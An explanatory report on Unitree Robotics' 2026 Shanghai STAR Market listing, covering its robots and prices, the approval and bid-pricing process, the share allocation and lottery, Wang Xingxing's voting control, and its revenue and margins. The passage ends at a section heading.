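# Unitree's Stock Market Listing: How a Chinese Humanoid Robot Maker Raised About $900 Million

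## What is Unitree, and what happened on 19 August 2026?

Unitree Robotics, based in Hangzhou in eastern China, makes four-legged robots and humanoid robots (machines with a human-like body, usually two legs and two arms). On 19 August 2026 its shares began trading on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for science and technology companies. Unitree had already sold 40,446,434 shares at 150.80 yuan (about $22.37) each, all of them new according to the issue notice in China Securities Journal (2026). The sale raised 6.099 billion yuan, or about $905 million, and the new shares made up a tenth of the company's shares afterward. The listing made Unitree the first humanoid robot maker on the A-share market (yuan shares traded on mainland China's exchanges), according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026). The shares closed their first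 day up more than 460%, according to Gordon's *Unitree, famous for its dancing robots, surges by 460%* (2026).

The claim that Unitree is the first listed humanoid robot maker is safer when limited to mainland China, because UBTech, a humanoid maker from Shenzhen, has traded in Hong Kong since 2023. *What does Unitree Robotics’ IPO mean for the humanoid industry?* (Wessling, 2026) also reports a wider claim by Unitree, that it is the first major legged robotics company to go public. That holds only if one discounts UBTech, perhaps because it also sells lawn mowers and vacuum cleaners. The mainland listing let mainland investors put money directly into one of the sector's leading companies, as the Morningstar analyst Kangyuxiao Li noted in ABC News' *Shares in Chinese humanoid robot maker Unitree soar in Shanghai trading debut* (2026).

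### From a student's robot dog to humanoids

Wang Xingxing, the founder, comes from Ningbo, south-east of Hangzhou, and was 26 or younger when he started the company. As a first-year engineering student, he had built a small two-legged robot from about 200 yuan of parts. In 2015, as a master's student at Shanghai University, he spent around 20,000 yuan (roughly $3,000) on his thesis project, an electric four-legged robot called XDog. It became popular online and attracted buyers and investors. Wang graduated in 2016, took a job at the drone maker DJI, left after two months and registered Unitree on 26 August that year.

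Unitree was short of money at first. According to its May 2026 prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*, Wang initially owned the whole company, which had a registered capital of 100,000 yuan, and he did not pay in the first 30,000 yuan until April 2018. Wang later said that the company sometimes struggled to meet its payroll in the first three years.

Unitree's early engineering choices still affect its products. Each joint in its robots has an electric motor, a set of gears called a reducer that turns the motor's fast spin into slower, stronger movement, and an encoder that measures the joint's angle. Motion control software uses these measurements to keep correcting the motors so that the robot stays upright. Unitree compares this software to the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. The company develops its own motors, reducers, robotic hands and lidar (a sensor that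 measures distance with laser light). It orders most machined parts from suppliers and leaves much of the circuit-board work to contractors.

Unitree credits this in-house work for its low costs. Its first product, the Laikago of 2017, was a redesigned XDog. The AlienGo followed in 2019 and the A1 in 2020. Prices fell from 16,000 yuan at retail for the Go1 in 2021 to 9,997 yuan, about $1,400 at the time, for the Go2 in 2023. Unitree also built the larger B series, starting with the B1 in 2022, for industrial customers, who used it for inspection. From 2023 to 2025 the company sold more than 33,000 quadrupeds.

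Starting with robot dogs made technical sense. Four-legged robots carry more and balance better than two-legged ones, and they are easier to control and maintain. Much of the technology also carries over to humanoids, and in August 2023 Unitree put its motors and control methods into its first humanoid, the full-size H1. The smaller G1 followed in May 2024 at a starting price below 100,000 yuan and became the company's first humanoid to sell in large numbers. According to Wessling, Unitree sold five humanoids in 2023 and 5,215 in 2025. Humanoids overtook quadrupeds in revenue in 2025.

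Unitree is a small company. At the end of 2025 it had 516 employees, 184 of them in research and development, and it relied on outside contractors for much of the assembly labour.

Most people in China know the robots from television. Sixteen H1s danced at the 2025 Spring Festival gala, which Gordon describes as the country's most-watched TV show, and 24 G1s and an H2 performed martial arts there in 2026. Unitree's robots also appeared in the 2023 Super Bowl pre-game show, according to the company's brochure (Unitree, 2026). Wang was invited to a meeting with President Xi Jinping in 2025, alongside the founders of Alibaba and the carmaker BYD.

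### The robots and their prices

Unitree's prices vary considerably by seller and country. Unitree sells the G1 on its website for $13,500 before tax and shipping, but tells customers to contact its sales staff about the taller H2. KrASIA's *Unitree’s new H2 brings “streamlined elegance” to humanoid robotics* put the H2's price at under $30,000 when it came out. The distributor RobotShop's listing, *Unitree H2 Humanoid Robot*, gives a price of $40,500 for American buyers, including tariffs.

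Public prices for the H1 are rare. *Humanoids*, a page from the Australian dealer CRK Photo Imaging, lists it at $181,500, presumably in Australian dollars, which is more than four times the dealer's price for a G1. *Unitree*, a page from the American reseller Robotics Center, lists the Go2 from $3,790, well above the Chinese launch price.

Unitree launched the R1, a light humanoid, in July 2025. In June 2026 it cut the robot's starting price in China from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan, according to eHangzhou's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026).

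| Robot | Type | Size and weight | Launched | Starting price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 | Small quadruped | 70 × 31 × 40 cm, 15 kg | 2023 | $3,790 (US reseller) |
| B2 | Industrial quadruped | 110 × 45 × 65 cm, 60 kg | 2023 | – |
| H1 | Full-size humanoid | 180 cm, 47 kg | 2023 | $181,500 (Australian dealer, presumably Australian dollars) |
| G1 | Mid-size humanoid | 132 cm, 35 kg | 2024 | $13,500 |
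| R1 | Light humanoid | 123 cm, 25 kg | 2025 | 29,900 yuan (about $4,400) |
| H2 | Full-size humanoid | 182 cm, 70 kg | 2025 | On request; $40,500 (US distributor, with tariffs) |

The basic G1 and R1, sold at the low starting prices, can walk, run, dance and carry out other set routines, but their owners cannot load new control software onto them. Customers who want to do that need the "EDU" version, which Unitree prices only on request. The G1's $13,500 starting price therefore does not apply to a laboratory that wants to test its own programs on the robot.

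Unitree's catalogue also includes more unusual products. The cheapest robot described as a humanoid is an upper body with two arms, which starts at $3,930 according to CnTechPost's *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930* (2026). At the other end of the range is the GD01, which weighs about 420 kilograms, switches between two legs and four, and can serve as a civilian vehicle. Unitree also makes a fitness device that uses the force control from its robot joints to provide resistance.

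Other companies also build on Unitree's hardware. In June 2026 the chip maker Nvidia, with Unitree as a partner, presented a reference humanoid, a standard design that other developers can start from. According to China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026), the robot's body has 31 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements), as many as the H2, and its hands come from another company, Sharpa.

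### Shares, valuation and profit

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. Every share sold in Unitree's IPO was new, so the proceeds, less fees, went to the company and none went to earlier owners. The new shares reduced the earlier owners' stakes, and Wang's direct holding fell from 23.8% to about 21.4%. He still controls the company because about 44 million of his shares carry ten votes each on most matters. Those shares, together with an employee share plan he controls, give him about 65% of the votes.

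The STAR Market, which ABC News likens to the Nasdaq, opened in 2019. Applicants must show that they are technology companies, and the tests include research spending, research staff and patents. Unitree passed easily. It had spent 265 million yuan on research over three years, where 80 million is enough, and it had 20 Chinese invention patents, where the minimum is seven. Passing does little to show that a company is a safe investment, and companies on this board must warn in their prospectuses of unstable earnings and a high risk of delisting.

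A company's market capitalisation is its share price multiplied by its total number of shares. Unitree has 404.46 million shares. At the offer price of 150.80 yuan, which buyers paid before trading began, its market capitalisation was 60.99 billion yuan, or about $9 billion. Buyers bought only a tenth of the shares, and the calculation applies the price they paid to the rest. A market capitalisation can therefore change by billions in a day without any money entering or leaving the company.

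Before the listing, Unitree's main outside backers were the delivery company Meituan (9.65%) and the venture capital firms HongShan, formerly Sequoia China (7.11%), and Matrix Partners China (5.45%). Tencent, Alibaba and Ant Group held much smaller stakes. Gordon also counts the AI company DeepSeek as a backer, but it bought its shares only in the offering, according to the list of investors in China Securities Journal.

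These investors had bought in at far lower valuations. In January 2024 Meituan paid 248 million yuan for 8% of Unitree, which implies a valuation of about 3.1 billion yuan. A funding round in June 2025 valued the company at 12.7 billion yuan. Tencent paid the equivalent of 36.71 yuan per current share in that round, about a quarter of what the public paid fourteen months later.

The last term, adjusted net profit, causes the most confusion in accounts of Unitree. Net profit is what remains of a company's income after all costs and taxes. Chinese companies must also report an adjusted figure that excludes one-off items. In 2025, Unitree's net profit was 278 million yuan and its adjusted net profit was 591 million.

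One transaction more than accounts for the gap. In June 2025 the employee share plan bought new shares at 1 yuan each, when outside investors were paying about 4,626 yuan. (Unitree later turned each of those shares into 126.) Under accounting rules such a discount is a cost, so the company booked 349 million yuan for it, although it paid out no cash. Together, other one-off items offset about 37 million yuan of that cost.

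The adjusted figure is probably the better guide to what the robot business earned in 2025. It can still overstate profit, since shares for employees are a real expense to the other owners. Wang holds plan interests equivalent to 9.54% of the pre-offering shares and is to pass them all on to staff over the coming years. Unitree has so far treated grants to individual employees as an ordinary cost, so later grants would presumably lower both profit figures.

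News reports use either profit figure, often without saying which. Gordon's 600 million yuan is the adjusted figure, rounded up, while Wessling's $41 million is the ordinary one. The shares look about twice as expensive when measured against ordinary profit. At the offer price, Unitree's market capitalisation was 219 times its ordinary profit for 2025, the ratio Xinhua reported, and 103 times its adjusted profit.

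## How was the offering approved, priced and shared out?

Unitree's shares began trading five months after the Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted its application. In that time, two authorities cleared the offering and 367 institutions submitted price bids. Nearly 9.8 million retail accounts also applied for shares, and at most one in 500 of them received any.

### Approval in 104 days

A company that wants to list on the STAR Market needs approval from both the exchange and the national regulator, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). The exchange does most of the checking. Its staff send the company written questions, and its listing committee then decides whether the company meets the listing conditions and has disclosed enough. The CSRC decides whether to register the offering. For Unitree, it considered the exchange's opinion and the company's own documents, according to China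 Daily's *Unitree gets regulatory nod for landmark IPO* (2026), and its approval was valid for 12 months.

Neither authority decides whether the shares are a good investment. Unitree states at the front of its May prospectus that official approval does not guarantee the accuracy of the documents, the company's profitability or the value of the shares.

Besides the technology tests, Unitree had to meet a size requirement because some of Wang's shares carry extra votes. It chose the option requiring an expected market capitalisation of at least 10 billion yuan, and cited the 12.7 billion yuan valuation from its June 2025 funding round.

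Unitree also had to cancel special rights held by its earlier investors. Under a shareholders' agreement from that same round, they could make Unitree buy back their shares if it failed to list. Such a right is a risk to new shareholders because the company may have to spend its cash buying out earlier ones. Unitree and its investors permanently cancelled the buyback right in 2025, before the listing application, and the investors' other special rights, such as priority in a liquidation, in January 2026.

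The exchange accepted the application on 20 March 2026, and its listing committee approved it 73 days later, on 1 June. The CSRC announced the registration on 2 July, 104 days after the application was accepted. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Unitree’s shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut, validates China’s hard-tech path*, call the 104 days a record. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* calls the 73 days a record too. The headline of an earlier China Daily article, *China's Unitree clears STAR market listing review in record 73 days* (2026), makes the same claim, but the article's text describes the review as one of the fastest of the year.

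Both counts leave out the work done in Unitree's earlier pre-review, a procedure that the CSRC introduced on the STAR Market in June 2025. The exchange examines a draft application confidentially and raises its questions before the company applies in public. The company can then fix problems without showing its figures to competitors, and fewer questions remain for the public review. Liu and Zhang credit this procedure for the speed.

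The prospectus gives a rough idea of how long the full process took. Unitree's auditors signed the accounts for the application on 15 October 2025, about five months before the exchange accepted it. Registration came about 260 days after the auditors signed, which is still quick but less startling than 73 days. A pre-review is enough to explain a short public phase, though official enthusiasm for robotics may also have helped.

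| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 March | The exchange accepts the application |
| 1 June | The listing committee approves it |
| 2 July | The CSRC announces the registration |
| 31 July | Unitree launches the offering |
| 5 August | Institutions bid in the price inquiry |
| 6 August | Unitree and its underwriter set the price |
| 10 August | Institutions and retail investors apply for shares |
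| 11 August | Retail lottery |
| 12 August | Successful applicants pay |
| 19 August | Trading begins |

### How the bidders arrived at almost the same price

Unitree and its underwriter, the investment bank CITIC Securities, set the price after a price inquiry, a one-day round of bidding among professional investors. Individuals could not take part. Most bidders needed to have held Shanghai-listed shares worth at least 60 million yuan on average over the previous 20 trading days. Each institution also had to file its own research report on Unitree, with a valuation model and a suggested price or price range. The top of a range could be at most 20% above the bottom, and the institution's bids normally had to fall within it. These rules are in Unitree's bidding notice (宇树科技, 2026).

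One institution may manage dozens of funds, and each fund bids through its own account. Bids from each account could range from 500,000 to 12.5 million shares. The maximum was nearly half the shares initially set aside for institutions and would have cost almost 1.9 billion yuan at the final price. A bid could not exceed the account's assets, but bidders did not have to put down a deposit.

The bids ran from 15.20 to 154.88 yuan a share, according to the issue notice of 7 August, 宇树科技 (2026). The lowest is exactly a tenth of 152 yuan, which is about where most bidders ended up, so it may have been a misplaced decimal point. Unitree and CITIC then narrowed the field:

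| Bids remaining | Accounts | Shares requested |
|---|---|---|
| All bids | 12,161 | 73.74 billion |
| Without invalid bids | 12,141 | 73.67 billion |
| Without the highest bids | 11,689 | 71.46 billion |
| Without bids below 150.80 yuan | 11,052 | 67.78 billion |

The invalid bids came from 20 accounts. Six had missing or inadequate documents, and the other 14 belonged to groups barred from bidding, such as parties with ties to the company or the underwriter.

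The underwriter then removed the highest bids, under a STAR Market trial announced in June 2024 that limits such removals to 3% of all the shares requested. The bids removed from Unitree's offering made up 2.9942%. They included every bid above 152.94 yuan, and bids at exactly 152.94 yuan for fewer than 5 million shares, because smaller requests are removed first when the price is the same. The 452 accounts behind these bids could not buy in the retail tranche either.

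CITIC and Unitree then calculated four figures from the remaining bids. For all bidders, the median was 152.39 yuan and the average, weighted by the number of shares requested, was 152.1538 yuan. For a narrower group of mutual funds, pension and social security funds, insurers and approved foreign investors, the median was 152.43 yuan and the weighted average was 152.2667 yuan. The lowest of the four, 152.1538 yuan, served as the ceiling, though a company may price its shares higher if it discloses by how much.

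Late on 6 August, Unitree set the price at 150.80 yuan a share (Huang and Hu, 2026, *Unitree Robotics Opens Subscriptions for Shanghai IPO*), which was 0.9% below the ceiling. In its notice, the company listed the factors it had weighed, including rivals' valuations, demand and its need for money, but gave no calculation for the price. It also warned there that the price was high relative to its sales, compared with two listed competitors. Bids below the final price dropped out, leaving 313 institutions.

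Bids between 150.80 and 152.94 yuan, a range of only 1.4%, accounted for 92% of all the shares requested in valid bids. It seems unlikely that several hundred institutions, each with its own valuation model, independently agreed so closely on the worth of a robot maker whose revenue had more than quadrupled in a year.

The rules give bidders a good reason to agree. All successful bidders pay the same price, whatever they bid, so a bid mainly determines whether a fund gets any shares. Suppose one fund values the shares at 300 yuan. If it bids that much, it lands in the top 3% and gets nothing. Another fund values them at 90 yuan but expects them to trade for far more. It would also get nothing by bidding its own valuation. Both funds do best by bidding whatever they expect everyone else to bid.

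One argument for excluding the highest bids is that it deters funds from bidding more than they think the shares are worth. Without the rule, a fund could bid 1,000 yuan to secure shares, knowing that it would pay only the common price, and if enough funds did this, they would push up that price. But the rule also excludes bids from investors who believe the shares are worth much more than the consensus, so the offer price is a better guide to what bidders expected each other to bid than to what they thought Unitree was worth.

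It is less clear how the bidders all arrived at 152 yuan. Before the inquiry, Chinese investment banks widely expected a valuation above 40 billion yuan and a price that could pass 100 yuan, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). The banks may have simply worked this out from Unitree's plan to raise 4.2 billion yuan for a tenth of its shares, which implies 42 billion yuan for the whole company and about 104 yuan a share. The bids were almost 50% higher than that. The most likely common reference point is the valuation report that underwriters in China normally give bidders.

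The rules also encourage bidders to request far more shares than they want. At the cut-off price, a large request is less likely to be excluded than a small one, and CITIC divided the institutional tranche in proportion to what each account had requested. An account that requested the maximum of 12.5 million shares got about 4,180, worth about 630,000 yuan. Valid requests totaled 10.2 trillion yuan, or about $1.5 trillion. Nobody had to show that much cash, and the total is a nearly meaningless measure of how much investors wanted to put into Unitree.

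### More money than Unitree had asked for

Reports give three different totals for the offering, all correct. Unitree had planned to spend 4.202 billion yuan (about $623 million) from the offering on four research and manufacturing projects. The sale raised 6.099 billion yuan, and Unitree kept 5.917 billion yuan (about $878 million) after costs of 182 million yuan.

| | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| Raised from investors | 6,099.3 |
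| Underwriting and sponsor's fees | −145.0 |
| Auditors | −18.3 |
| Lawyers | −11.0 |
| Published notices, stamp duty and other costs | −7.9 |
| Received by Unitree | 5,917.1 |
| Planned spending on the four projects | 4,201.7 |
| Surplus | 1,715.4 |

Gasgoo's *19,414 Winning Numbers, Unitree Robotics Announces Lottery Results* puts the surplus at nearly 1.90 billion yuan, because it compares the planned spending with the money raised before costs. The whole surplus came from the share price, since Unitree sold exactly 40.4 million shares, the minimum in the May prospectus.

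As sponsor, CITIC vouched for the application, and as underwriter it helped set the price and earned most of the fees. Before the offering, a private equity fund managed by CITIC also owned 4.15% of Unitree, and CITIC's investment arm owned another 0.34%. At the offer price, those holdings were worth almost 2.5 billion yuan, many times the 145 million yuan in fees, although part of the fund presumably belongs to outside investors. The fund also nominated one of Unitree's directors, and the investment arm gave up the voting rights on its shares.

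The STAR Market partly guards against sponsors pushing up the price by requiring them to buy some of the shares and hold them for two years. The required portion falls as the offering grows, from 5% of an offering below 1 billion yuan to 2% of one above 5 billion. Unitree provisionally set aside 5% for CITIC when it launched the sale. The price of 150.80 yuan a share took the offering above 5 billion yuan, so CITIC's investment arm had to buy only 2%, for 122 million yuan, which was less than the bank earned in fees.

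### Who received the shares

Unitree divided the offering into three parts. It reserved 20% for a strategic placement, in which chosen investors commit to buying before they know the price and accept a ban on selling. After an adjustment on the day of the applications, professional bidders received 56% in the institutional tranche ("offline" in Chinese filings) and individuals 24% in the retail tranche ("online"). The final allotment notice from Unitree has the details:

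| Buyer | Shares | Million yuan | May sell from |
|---|---|---|---|
| National social security fund | 933,402 | 140.8 | August 2027 |
| DeepSeek | 933,399 | 140.8 | August 2029 |
| Kunlun Capital (China National Petroleum) | 903,290 | 136.2 | August 2027 |
| Investment arm of China Southern Power Grid | 903,290 | 136.2 | August 2027 |
| Tianyi Capital (China Telecom) | 903,290 | 136.2 | August 2027 |
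| Shanghai Qishan (Tencent) | 903,290 | 136.2 | June 2028 |
| CITIC's investment arm | 808,928 | 122.0 | August 2028 |
| First staff plan | 1,356,100 | 204.5 | August 2027 |
| Second staff plan | 444,297 | 67.0 | August 2029 |
| Institutional tranche | 22,650,148 | 3,415.6 | 90% at once, 10% from February 2027 |
| Retail tranche | 9,707,000 | 1,463.8 | At once |

The large companies among the strategic investors had to offer Unitree something besides money. Unitree looked for customers that would test or order its robots, AI companies that could do research with it, and industrial groups that could introduce it to their own clients. An oil company, a power grid and a telecom operator fit the first group well because they all have sites to inspect. But Unitree published no purchase commitments alongside the allotment.

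DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company known for its language models, attracted the most attention, though its stake is small. It paid 140.8 million yuan (about $21 million) for 0.23% of Unitree, which carries 0.12% of the votes. It agreed not to sell its shares for three years, while most of the others agreed to one year, so it evidently did not buy for a quick profit on the listing. The criteria suggest that it was included for joint research on AI models for robots.

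Tencent already owned 2.2 million Unitree shares, which it bought for 80 million yuan in June 2025. In the offering, it paid 136 million yuan for another 900,000, bringing its total to about 3.1 million, or 0.76% of the company. Tencent cannot sell the new shares until June 2028, because the ban on selling them runs for three years from the date of its first purchase.

The biggest block in the placement went to Unitree's staff through two plans. The July notice listed 161 employees in one plan and 10 in the other, who together invested 271.5 million yuan, an average of about 1.6 million yuan each. They paid the full offer price, whereas the older employee share plan had bought its last batch of shares at a tiny fraction of their value.

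In the institutional tranche, mutual funds, pension funds, insurers and similar investors received 85% of the shares. They got no real preference over all other bidders, receiving 3.342 shares for every 10,000 requested, compared with 3.339. Every institution paid for its allotment in full.

### Why reports give odds of both 8,000 and 5,500 to one

Individuals could enter the lottery if they had held at least 10,000 yuan of Shanghai-listed shares on average over the 20 trading days to 6 August. Every 5,000 yuan of holdings earned one lottery number, and each winning number gave the right to buy 500 shares for 75,400 yuan. Nobody could apply for more than 6,000 shares, or 12 numbers. Applicants paid nothing unless they won, according to the issue notice, 宇树科技 (2026).

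Retail investors applied for 53.64 billion shares, 8,288.82 times the 6.471 million Unitree had first set aside for them. This triggered a transfer of shares from institutions to individuals. When retail demand is more than 50 times supply, 5% of the shares outside the strategic placement are transferred, rising to 10% when demand is more than 100 times supply. The transfer of 3.236 million shares increased the retail tranche to 9.707 million, which reduced demand to 5,526 times supply.

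Both figures are right. The higher one compares demand with the shares first on offer, and the lower one with the shares individuals received. The lower figure matches the official success rate of 0.01809759% for each lottery number.

A typical applicant had more than one number, so neither figure represents their odds. The 9.78 million accounts had about 107 million numbers, an average of 11 each, so nearly everyone must have applied for close to the maximum. Someone with the maximum of 12 numbers had about a 1 in 460 chance of getting shares.

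China Daily's figure of 2,760.67 times for institutional demand includes bids below the offer price. Without those bids, demand was 2,618.30 times the shares first set aside for institutions, or about 2,990 times the number left after some were moved out of the institutional tranche.

The success rate was the lowest in the STAR Market's history. The small number of shares on offer must explain nearly all of the difference from the memory chip maker CXMT, which listed shortly before. CXMT drew applications from 9.43 million accounts, only about 4% fewer than Unitree, but its success rate was about 0.47%, some 26 times higher. *A股人形机器人第一股宇树科技中签结果公布* (2026), which reports these figures, treats Unitree's low rate as indirect evidence of investors' enthusiasm for humanoid robots, but the comparison with CXMT weakens that interpretation.

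Applying was also free, and new shares on the mainland exchanges in 2026 had risen by an average of 276% on their first day, so people had a reason to apply even if they had no opinion about robots. A few winners did not pay, which left 8,734 shares to CITIC, according to Unitree's result notice. That was less than 0.1% of the retail tranche.

### How many shares could change hands on the first day

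Most of Unitree's 404.46 million shares could not trade on 19 August. The free float, meaning the shares that owners were allowed to sell, came only from the retail and institutional tranches:

- Retail investors could sell all 9,707,000 of their shares.
- Institutions could sell 20,380,720 of theirs. Each account had to keep a tenth of its allotment for six months, which held back 2,269,428 shares.

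That makes 30,087,720 shares, or 7.44% of the company, which matches Unitree's listing notice. At the offer price they were worth about 4.5 billion yuan, compared with 61 billion for the whole company. The notice warns that there might be too few shares for orderly trading, and this shortage matters for what happened to the price afterward.

The small size of the float was partly Unitree's choice. Chinese companies normally have to sell at least 25% of their shares when they list, but those with a share capital above 400 million yuan can sell as little as 10%. After the offering, Unitree had 404 million shares with a face value of 1 yuan each, which put its share capital just above that threshold. Selling 25% would have diluted the earlier owners more and put far more shares on the market.

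The bans on selling will end in stages. The institutions' remaining 2.27 million shares become tradable in February 2027, which will make little difference. August 2027 could bring a much larger change. About 5 million shares from the strategic placement become tradable then, and some of the earlier owners' shares could too. Some of those owners are barred from selling for 36 months and others for at least 12. Excluding Wang and the older employee share plan, they hold 237 million shares, almost eight times the first-day float. If most of them face only the shorter ban, the supply of tradable shares could multiply within a few days, though some of these investors may prefer to wait before selling.

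### Wang's votes

The investors who bought shares in the offering, from DeepSeek to the lottery winners, together now own 10% of Unitree but have 5% of the votes on most matters, because Wang's Class A shares carry ten votes each. The shareholders created Class A shares in May 2025, when Unitree became a joint-stock company. Wang's other 42.6 million shares carry one vote each, like everyone else's.

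| | Share of company after the offering | Share of votes on most matters |
|---|---|---|
| Wang directly | 21.4% | 60.3% |
| Older employee share plan, which Wang controls | 9.8% | 5.0% |
| Buyers in the offering | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Other earlier owners | 58.7% | 29.6% |

Wang can pass any ordinary resolution alone. Some decisions need two-thirds of the votes at the meeting, and the offering cut his share of all votes from 68.8% to 65.3%, just below that threshold. In practice this makes little difference, because he regains two-thirds if the holders of 6% of the other votes stay away, and small shareholders rarely all take part.

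A company he controls manages the employee share plan and casts its votes, so he would not lose those votes just by passing his interests in the plan on to staff.

On some matters every share counts equally:

- changes to the company's articles of association, or to the number of votes that Class A shares carry
- the appointment and removal of independent directors, audit committee members and the auditor of its regular reports
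- mergers, divisions, spin-offs and the closing of the company.

Wang and the employee plan then have 31.3% of the votes, so other shareholders could together outvote them on matters such as appointing a new auditor. Changing the extra voting rights requires two-thirds of the votes at the meeting. Wang and the plan would fall slightly short of the third needed to block such a change if every shareholder voted, but would probably have enough at a normal meeting with lower turnout.

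The rule protecting independent directors offers less protection at the start than it appears to, because Wang and the employee plan together nominated all three of them. Wang also nominated himself and two senior employees to the nine-member board, and the staff chose another director, who runs the algorithm and software work. Only two directors came from outside investors, one from CITIC's fund and one from a Beijing robotics fund. The latter is also on the board of Galbot, another Chinese robot company.

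The earlier investors accepted this arrangement unanimously, while new investors could only accept it or not buy shares. Unitree may not create more Class A shares after the listing, except proportionally when it issues shares to all shareholders. Wang may not sell his Class A shares on the market, and any he transfers become ordinary shares with one vote each. His shares also convert if he dies, leaves his post, can no longer do the job or hands the votes to another person. If control of the company changes, every remaining Class A share loses its extra votes.

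## Where do Unitree's revenue and profit come from?

Sales of robots and robot components brought in about 98% of Unitree's 2025 revenue of 1.699 billion yuan (about $252 million). Rentals, technical services and similar work brought in 23 million yuan. The table gives the audited figures from Unitree's May prospectus, along with gross margins. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the goods, before research, marketing and other running costs.

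| | Revenue 2023 (million yuan) | 2024 | 2025 | Gross margin 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrupeds | 119 | 231 | 698 | 43.71% | 51.65% | 56.72% |
| Humanoids | 3 | 107 | 868 | 87.67% | 69.26% | 63.18% |
| Components | 27 | 45 | 104 | 48.76% | 56.94% | 59.36% |
| Other | 10 | 10 | 30 | – | – | – |
| Whole company | 159 | 393 | 1,699 | 44.75% | 57.22% | 60.44% |

Humanoids accounted for 58% of Unitree's revenue growth in 2025. Their gross margin fell that year, but it was still higher than that of quadrupeds. The company's overall margin rose because quadrupeds became more profitable and humanoids made up a larger share of sales.

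The humanoid margin of 87.67% in 2023 means very little. It comes from five early H1 robots, which Unitree sold for an average of 593,000 yuan each when hardly anyone else had a humanoid to sell. Unitree says the figure is not comparable with later years.

### More robots at lower prices

Dividing each product line's revenue and cost by the number of robots sold gives an average price and cost per robot. These averages combine cheap and expensive models, so they change with the mix of models sold as well as when Unitree changes its prices.

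| Per robot, in yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrupeds sold | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Average price | 38,251 | 32,307 | 30,283 |
| Average production cost | 21,531 | 15,621 | 13,106 |
| Gross profit | 16,720 | 16,686 | 17,177 |
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price | 593,420 | 260,431 | 166,411 |
| Average production cost | 73,180 | 80,067 | 61,278 |
| Gross profit | 520,240 | 180,364 | 105,133 |

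Unitree made almost the same gross profit on each quadruped every year from 2023 to 2025, about 17,000 yuan. The average cost fell by 8,400 yuan over that period, and the average price fell by nearly as much. The margin rose mainly because the same profit was a larger share of a lower price. Total gross profit from quadrupeds grew because Unitree sold seven times as many.

The gross profit on each humanoid, by contrast, fell by more than 40% from 2024 to 2025, because the average price fell by 36% and the average cost by only 23%. Much of this reflects the shift from the full-size H1 to the smaller and cheaper G1, but Unitree also cut its prices in 2025, citing growing competition as one reason.

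Higher sales volume more than made up for lower prices. Unitree calculates that the additional humanoids would have added 1,251 million yuan of revenue at 2024 prices, but lower prices reduced that gain by 490 million yuan.

### What the average humanoid really sold for

Unitree reports that it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 and sold 5,215. Its humanoid revenue of 868 million yuan averages 166,400 yuan (about $24,700) per robot sold. Dividing by 5,500 instead gives about 158,000 yuan (about $23,400), which is too low because the revenue covers only robots that the accounts treat as sold. The other 300 or so were probably still on their way to customers or awaiting acceptance at the end of the year. Unitree then had 37 million yuan of shipped but unsold goods on its books, enough to account for those robots at their average cost.

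Both averages are far above the advertised starting prices. The basic G1 costs $13,500, or about 91,000 yuan, and the R1 started at 39,900 yuan in 2025. If all 5,215 humanoids had sold for 100,000 yuan each, slightly more than the basic G1's launch price in China, they would have brought in 522 million yuan. So at least 346 million yuan, or 40% of humanoid revenue, must have come from the amounts buyers paid above 100,000 yuan per robot, for larger models such as the H1, programmable EDU versions and optional extras.

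Many final buyers paid more than the average suggests, because revenue excludes value-added tax and because dealers, who accounted for 38% of Unitree's sales across all products, presumably add a markup.

The average could fall quickly if the R1 sells well. Its current starting price of 29,900 yuan is less than half what the average humanoid cost to make in 2025, so Unitree can make money on the basic version only if it is much cheaper to build than its predecessors.

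### How in-house parts lower the cost

Materials made up 82% of Unitree's production costs in 2025, direct labour 8% and factory overheads 10%. Those costs therefore depend far more on the price of parts than on how fast workers assemble them.

A robot maker that buys finished joints pays for the supplier's development costs and profit as well as the metal and electronics. Unitree designs the motor, the reducer and the controller (the electronics that regulate the motor) to fit together in one joint. It assembles both the joints and its lidar itself.

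The components business gives a rough idea of the saving. Unitree sells robot arms, lidar units and other parts to outside customers at a gross margin of 59%, which means it charges about 2.5 times what they cost to make. A competitor that paid those prices would have much higher costs for each robot, although a large buyer could surely negotiate a discount.

Unitree's humanoids and quadrupeds share some parts, so each robot dog sold helps the company spread design costs over more units and gives it more bargaining power with suppliers. Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026), in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, likewise attribute the company's lead in humanoids to its lead in quadrupeds.

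The average cost of a quadruped fell by 39% over two years, but it is hard to say how much of the saving comes from in-house design and how much from scale. Sales rose sevenfold in the same period, and Unitree also cites better production methods and cheaper purchasing.

Workers assemble most of Unitree's robots in-house by hand. Many of them are employed by contractors, which Unitree paid 68 million yuan in 2025. At the end of that year, all its production machinery had a book value of 11.2 million yuan, equal to about 67 humanoids at their average price. Manual assembly keeps investment low while designs change quickly, but Unitree has yet to show that it can run large automated production.

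Unitree's gross margin is unusually high for the industry. KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins* points out that it even exceeds Apple's. The prospectus compares Unitree with four Chinese robot makers in 2025:

| Company | Main products | Revenue (million yuan) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | Humanoids and quadrupeds | 1,699 | 60.4% |
| Deep Robotics | Quadrupeds | 337 | 52.8% |
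| Dobot | Robot arms that work beside people | 493 | 46.5% |
| Leju | Humanoids | 258 | 40.8% |
| UBTech | Humanoids, education and household robots | 2,001 | 37.7% |

Deep Robotics is the most informative comparison because it sells mostly quadrupeds. Its margin was only four percentage points below the 56.7% that Unitree earned on quadrupeds, even though Unitree had twice the quadruped revenue. The type of robot and customers' willingness to pay therefore probably explain much of Unitree's high margin. Unitree acknowledges that product differences are one of the main reasons for the margin gap with its competitors.

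### From gross profit to two net profits in 2025

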